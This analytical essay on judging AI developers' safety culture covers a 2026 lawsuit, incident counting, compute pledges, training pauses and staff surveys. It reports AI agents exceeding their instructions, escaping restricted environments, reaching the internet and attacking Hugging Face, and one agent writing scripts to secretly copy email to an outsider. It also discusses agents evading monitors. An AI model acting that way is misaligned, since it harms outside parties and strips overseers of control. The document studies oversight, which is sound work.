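The companies that publish least look better in the table than they should. Anyone can criticise OpenAI for the five and a half hours on 19 July because OpenAI published the times. A developer that released only a short statement would have a row of unknowns, which an assessor should treat as a reason to ask for the logs, not as a better result.

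### Eighty incidents and a lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. He calls the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public.

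Bonta makes his allegations "on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for claims a party has yet to prove. No court has ruled on them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying misbehaving agents.

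The number of known incidents alone is not enough to judge OpenAI's culture. Readers may infer one from the other because Bonta's public statement, quoted in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), mentions the culture and the "80 known incidents" in the same sentence. But OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, according to METR, and 80 incidents in 100,000 runs would be much worse than 80 in 100 million.

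The number also depends on what OpenAI counted. According to IBTimes UK, these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A United Nations panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider. A careful safety team would want to record that case, even though it falls outside a strict reading of the panel's definition. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident, 700 agents or, using the lawsuit's figure, 17,600 actions.

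Bonta has better evidence than the total. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI's own report confirms part of this: staff let a test continue after the alert on 27 June, and the company resumed hacking tests two days after finding a serious compromise. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

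How people respond to a problem they have seen is a better indicator of culture than how many problems they have. Still, this is one episode, and a wrong decision by the staff on call does not establish that executives put growth first. Better evidence would be messages in which someone asked to stop the tests and a manager refused because of a deadline, or a full search that found no such messages.

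Bonta's and OpenAI's accounts also conflict over how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI already knew about the break-in by 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Checking the alert logs and emails should establish which account is right.

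Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office details of all the incidents, whereas Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively. A list of the 80 incidents with four dates for each would be much more useful than the total, because the same total would look like an achievement if OpenAI's own alarms had caught 75 of them within an hour.

### Looking harder and finding more

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios report relayed in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Such a search will turn up incidents from months earlier. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published its first six reports under a new disclosure system that month. The number of known incidents would therefore have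 risen that autumn even if the models had behaved no worse than in spring.

Suppose Alder's agents work two million hours in a year. Alder reviews half the records, chosen at random, and finds 40 incidents. Birch's agents work 500,000 hours, and Birch reviews 2 per cent of the records and finds two. A newspaper would report 40 against two. If reviewers recognise every incident in the records they read, the estimates are:

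Alder: 40 / 0.5 = 80 incidents, or 4 per 100,000 hours

Birch: 2 / 0.02 = 100 incidents, or 20 per 100,000 hours

Birch's estimated rate is five times Alder's, although Birch found only two incidents, a twentieth as many as Alder. With so few cases, the 95 per cent range for Birch runs from about 2 to 72 per 100,000 hours, so its agents could even cause incidents less often than Alder's. Birch should read more of its records before anyone draws a conclusion about which developer's rate is lower.

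Hours are also a crude measure of exposure, because an agent has fewer chances to cause a disaster in an hour of tidying a spreadsheet than in an hour of being tested on hacking with the safeguards off. A developer that moved its agents to less risky work would lower its rate without getting any better at containment, so it should report the riskiest kinds of work separately.

Once a number becomes a target, people have a reason to make it smaller. If Alder's managers lose their bonuses when incidents rise, the easiest way to keep the count down is to review fewer records. They could also reclassify an escape as "unexpected but harmless", as Canadian firms could lower their lost-time injury rates by giving injured workers lighter duties.

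A lawsuit can have the same effect. Other developers have seen California use a figure against OpenAI that, by the state's account, came from OpenAI itself. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000, though California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. A company lawyer might reasonably advise the safety team to write less down. METR similarly worried during its investigation that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and it acknowledges that this influenced its judgements about drafting and redaction.

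But excusing a company for whatever it discloses would be unfair to its victims. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage, according to the lawsuit. A regulator could instead impose the heaviest penalties for late notification and concealment. A developer could still choose not to look for incidents, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum share of records to review and have an outsider recheck some of them.

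## Staff, money and the authority to stop a release

Birch could read half of its agents' records instead of 2 per cent, but it would need staff to do it. Suppose it hires ten reviewers and tells its customers that its safety team has grown by a quarter. If each reviewer spends four days a week helping with product launches, the ten supply the working time of two. If they can't open the research department's records, they will miss whatever the riskiest agents do. And unless they have the authority to stop a release, a manager can tell a reviewer who finds an escape the afternoon before a launch to write it up next week.

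Headcount and budget are inputs. They are still worth knowing, because too small a number can rule out capacity. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before anyone falls ill, so a team of two cannot do it. A large number establishes much less. To find out whether a team can use its people, an assessor could ask about five things:

| What the team needs | Question | Record to check |
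|---|---|---|
| Time | How many hours went to safety work in the month before the last launch? | Rotas and work tickets for that month |
| Skill | Can a team member repeat an old test and get the right answer? | Her result beside the original |
| Access to information | Did the team see the test results before the release decision? | Logs of who opened the results, and when |
| Authority | Who can stop a training run without asking, and what happened to past requests to stop one? | Access rights, and a list of requests that includes refusals |
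| Replacements | Who did the work in the month after the last departure? | Handover notes, and the names on that month's alarms |

Safety researchers also need computing power, or compute, because they cannot study a large model without running it. OpenAI once promised them a large amount of compute.

### The 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

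OpenAI's pledge to superalignment research amounts to less than a fifth of its compute. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, so that the pledge came to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI then used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 750 in total. It could keep its pledge while giving superalignment research 10 per cent of its compute in the first year, about 1 per cent in the fourth and 2.7 per cent overall.

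The wording also left the schedule open. A source familiar with the team said nobody ever told its members whether to expect 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Under the last schedule, OpenAI could not break the pledge before 2027.

About six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team's quarterly budget never came close to 20 per cent, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Several sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, while another said it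 had existed from the start. The sources also said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Superalignment apparently depended on Sutskever for its authority, as Alder depended on one engineer for its skill.

In the summer of 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20 per cent of its computing resources on AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to honour the commitment over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then described the commitment in a post as covering "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

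OpenAI has a point, because it said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, and it did not promise all the compute to one team. But in the same announcement it dedicated the compute to controlling superintelligent systems and described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If a filter for ChatGPT counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could meet the broader promise without doing any more of the research it had announced.

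The reports are good evidence that the team lacked compute, since several people agreed and Leike made the complaint under his own name, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. To settle that, an assessor would need to know how much compute the company had secured in July 2023 and how much each project has used in every quarter since.

### Moving engineers to safety work

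A transfer of staff is harder to redefine than a share of compute, because another team loses those people. In August 2026, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That total doesn't show how many went to security, and reliability work, which keeps a service online, has little to do with containing a model.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. These people could otherwise have been building the next model, so the transfer is fairly good evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

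Moving staff is not yet evidence of an effect. Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that figure only counts completed work. Readers also need to know how many serious flaws are still open, and how long they have been open. Amodei added that AI searches were uncovering problems on this scale across the industry, so Anthropic might have found most of the 18,000 without moving anyone.

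Because Anthropic moved engineers in stages, it could compare how repair times changed in teams that received them early and in teams that had to wait. Viswanathan and colleagues made a similar comparison of injuries at certified and uncertified workplaces. The comparison would be imperfect, since Anthropic probably sent engineers first to the teams that needed them most. Anthropic should also check in June whether the engineers are still on those teams.

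### Did a safety finding change anything?

An assessor learns more about a team's authority from a decision in which the company gave something up. She should ask whether a safety finding has ever changed a launch, a training run or a deadline. She needs the plan from before the finding, the finding, the decision it led to, and the result that allowed work to continue. Suppose Alder planned a launch for 1 May, found in April that the model hid its mistakes, and launched on 1 June. If a chip shortage had already delayed the launch to June, the finding did not change the launch date.

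In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions that may pass this test:

| Decision | Stated reason | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Restarted the largest run on 28 August |
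| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by its models during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Had resumed most reinforcement learning by 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay reliably within its instructions | The model's release | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
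| Anthropic, November | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Planned to start in January |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused the run in August to harden and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. This was a better decision than the one on 27 June, when OpenAI staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

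Anthropic's summer pause was narrower, affecting hacking tests and the riskier training environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A narrow pause can be the better decision if the company knows where the danger is, but otherwise the company may stop one dangerous activity and continue another.

The September pause at OpenAI produced the best evidence, because it involved testing and repairs that a pause for show would not have needed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired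 the flaws it found and cut the models off from the internet before it resumed training.

OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A capable agent might still find one with some effort. The company had promised to resume only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards. Outsiders can't verify that confidence, but they could have verified whether the company met a standard set in advance, such as requiring the monitors to detect all of 300 escape attempts.

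When OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model told users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the announcement. If OpenAI published both models' results on the same test, readers could see whether the new model met the original standard or OpenAI had changed it.

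Shelving a release does nothing about the risk inside the company, as Anthropic told Axios in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Employees of both companies had told Axios that some new models were harder to control and might never reach the public. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. OpenAI's September pause also covered internal use, so it is more relevant to containment than the shelved release.

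### Law, reputation and timing

A company may stop work for reasons other than safety, such as the law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring only after OpenAI made 20 concessions. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. California can also fine OpenAI for breaking its own framework. If these rules caused the pauses, the pauses are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without the rules. They still show that somebody at OpenAI could stop a training run, whereas Birch has not shown that anyone there can.

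Concern for reputation is harder to rule out as a motive for the pauses. OpenAI announced the August pause after the Hugging Face attack had become public, when almost any company would have wanted to look careful. Bad publicity is a less likely cause of the September pause if it began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites. Counting back 11 days from 1 October puts the start of the pause on 20 September, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) places it in the following week, after the disclosure. The exact hour it began would be in OpenAI's computer logs.

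OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and one day before its own developer conference. The meeting gave OpenAI a reason to appear responsible, but the conference would have been a good occasion to show a new model. A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI might have held it back even if it cared only about sales. But OpenAI was also raising money and competing with Anthropic, which gave it reasons to avoid a delay. That competition is also a reason to look closely at how the delay ended, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

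Decisions that a company does not publicise are easier to interpret, because a wish for good publicity cannot easily explain them. Zico Kolter chairs the committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent that oversees safety and can halt a release. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. The company did not publicise these delays, so his testimony is good evidence that the committee has real authority, although Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used it.

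The committee may lack the other things in the table of questions. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September that they had any staff of their own to oversee the company. It also couldn't establish whether OpenAI had told them about the earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face, which matters because the committee can't stop something it hasn't heard about. Except for Kolter, every director of the non-profit also sat on the board of the company it was supposed to oversee.

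Anthropic's November delay raises a different doubt, because no incident forced it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of initial training and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. An assessor could check without a whistleblower by comparing October's training schedule with what the computers did in December.

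Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but this is weak evidence because they could have risen for other reasons. If investors did like the delay, Anthropic gave up less than it appeared to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* goes further than the other reports and claims that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models. The passage that StanislavKrym quotes from Amodei's essay mentions only the training delay. Scripps News also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, which would be simple to check from access logs.

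### Promises to pause that changed

The companies made these decisions while weakening their written commitments to make them. In July 2026, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the reviewers as calling this "moving the goalposts", and notes that the institute behind the index and several of its reviewers have long campaigned on extreme risks from AI. Their views may affect how harshly they judge a change, but readers can check the changes themselves by comparing the old and new texts.

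The most prominent change was Anthropic's. It had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead. Amodei has since argued that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

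Another reader of StanislavKrym's post put numbers on this kind of reasoning. Suppose a developer believes that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if it leads, and 60 per cent if somebody else does. If it stops alone and the others carry on, the chance falls by 20 points. But stopping might also persuade the others to slow down. Let q be the chance of that, and suppose AI would then turn out well 90 per cent of the time. Stopping is as good as continuing when:

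0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.8, so q = 2/3

With these invented figures, the developer should stop only if it thinks the others are more than 67 per cent likely to follow. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure, which is the developer's opinion of itself. If every developer has the same opinion of itself, none will stop.

To tell adaptation from retreat, an assessor can ask what the company learned and whether the new rule still specifies a result that would make the company stop. Alder's biology test turned out to be too easy to indicate danger. Alder has adapted if it adopts a harder test and keeps the duty to stop, but it has retreated if it replaces that duty with a promise to "consider appropriate measures", even if its criticism of the old test was correct. A company deserves more suspicion if it rewrites a rule a week before the rule would apply.

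By this standard, Anthropic's change is partly a retreat. Karnofsky's argument that rigid rules distort a company's assessment of risk is a reason to adapt those rules. The argument about competitors may justify going ahead, but it doesn't justify calling the new policy equally protective, because a dangerous model does not become safer when a rival builds one too.

OpenAI kept its stronger wording but added a weaker document. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, provides for stopping development when a model reaches a "critical" level of capability. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework omits that provision, largely covers models in external use, and is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties in California. An assessor should ask which document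 staff would follow if the two conflicted.

She could also look at what happened when a model reached the threshold. OpenAI paused some work as Astra approached the critical level for hacking and announced new safeguards. By September, it had classified Astra as critical and restarted its largest training run, but it had not updated the Preparedness Framework to specify the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI had intended to specify them before any model became that capable, though it can fairly say that it developed its safeguards in response to new evidence. A team that has to write a standard during a launch is under pressure to write one that the model meets.

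A developer's conduct and the wording of its policy can therefore move in opposite directions. The newsletter Transformer reported Anthropic's change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*, and nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run that no rule required it to delay. The delay is encouraging, but it was voluntary, so outsiders have no rule to enforce next time.

### Asking the staff

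Employees usually know whether a manager would support them if they tried to stop a launch, and researchers can use safety-climate surveys to ask them. Safety climate is staff's shared perception of how much their organisation values safety when it conflicts with speed or cost. A typical question for Alder might be whether people agree that "my manager would back me if I delayed a release over a safety concern".

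*Workplace Safety* (2009), a meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues, combined earlier research on the factors associated with safe behaviour and with accidents. Workers' knowledge and motivation were most strongly related to how safely they behaved, closely followed by safety climate. Accidents and injuries were most strongly associated with group safety climate, meaning the perceptions of safety that team members share. This gives assessors a good reason to report results for each team, because a company-wide average could hide a poor result among the 12 people who handle alarms at night.

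An association does not show that a better climate prevents accidents, because workers who have just seen a colleague injured may give their employer a lower score. The findings also come from workplaces where people can see many of the hazards. Alder's staff may sincerely praise its attitude to safety without knowing that its models have found a way onto the internet.

Scores can also improve because unhappy people leave. Suppose six members of a ten-person team rate the climate 4 out of 5 and the other four rate it 2, for an average of 3.2. If those four resign, the average rises to 4.0, although the team has lost its most worried members. Superalignment's former members would not have appeared in any later survey of the team because it no longer existed. Exit interviews would help, as long as people can speak freely. Until 2024, OpenAI's departing employees had to sign agreements under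 which they could lose their shares for criticising the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this, and it has since changed the terms. But its recent dismissals of safety researchers may also make employees careful about what they write in a survey.

An outsider should therefore run the survey, guarantee anonymity and ask about events as well as opinions. She could ask how many people requested a delay in the past year and what happened to each request. If 30 people at Alder say they requested one but the official list contains only four, she should find out what happened to the other 26.
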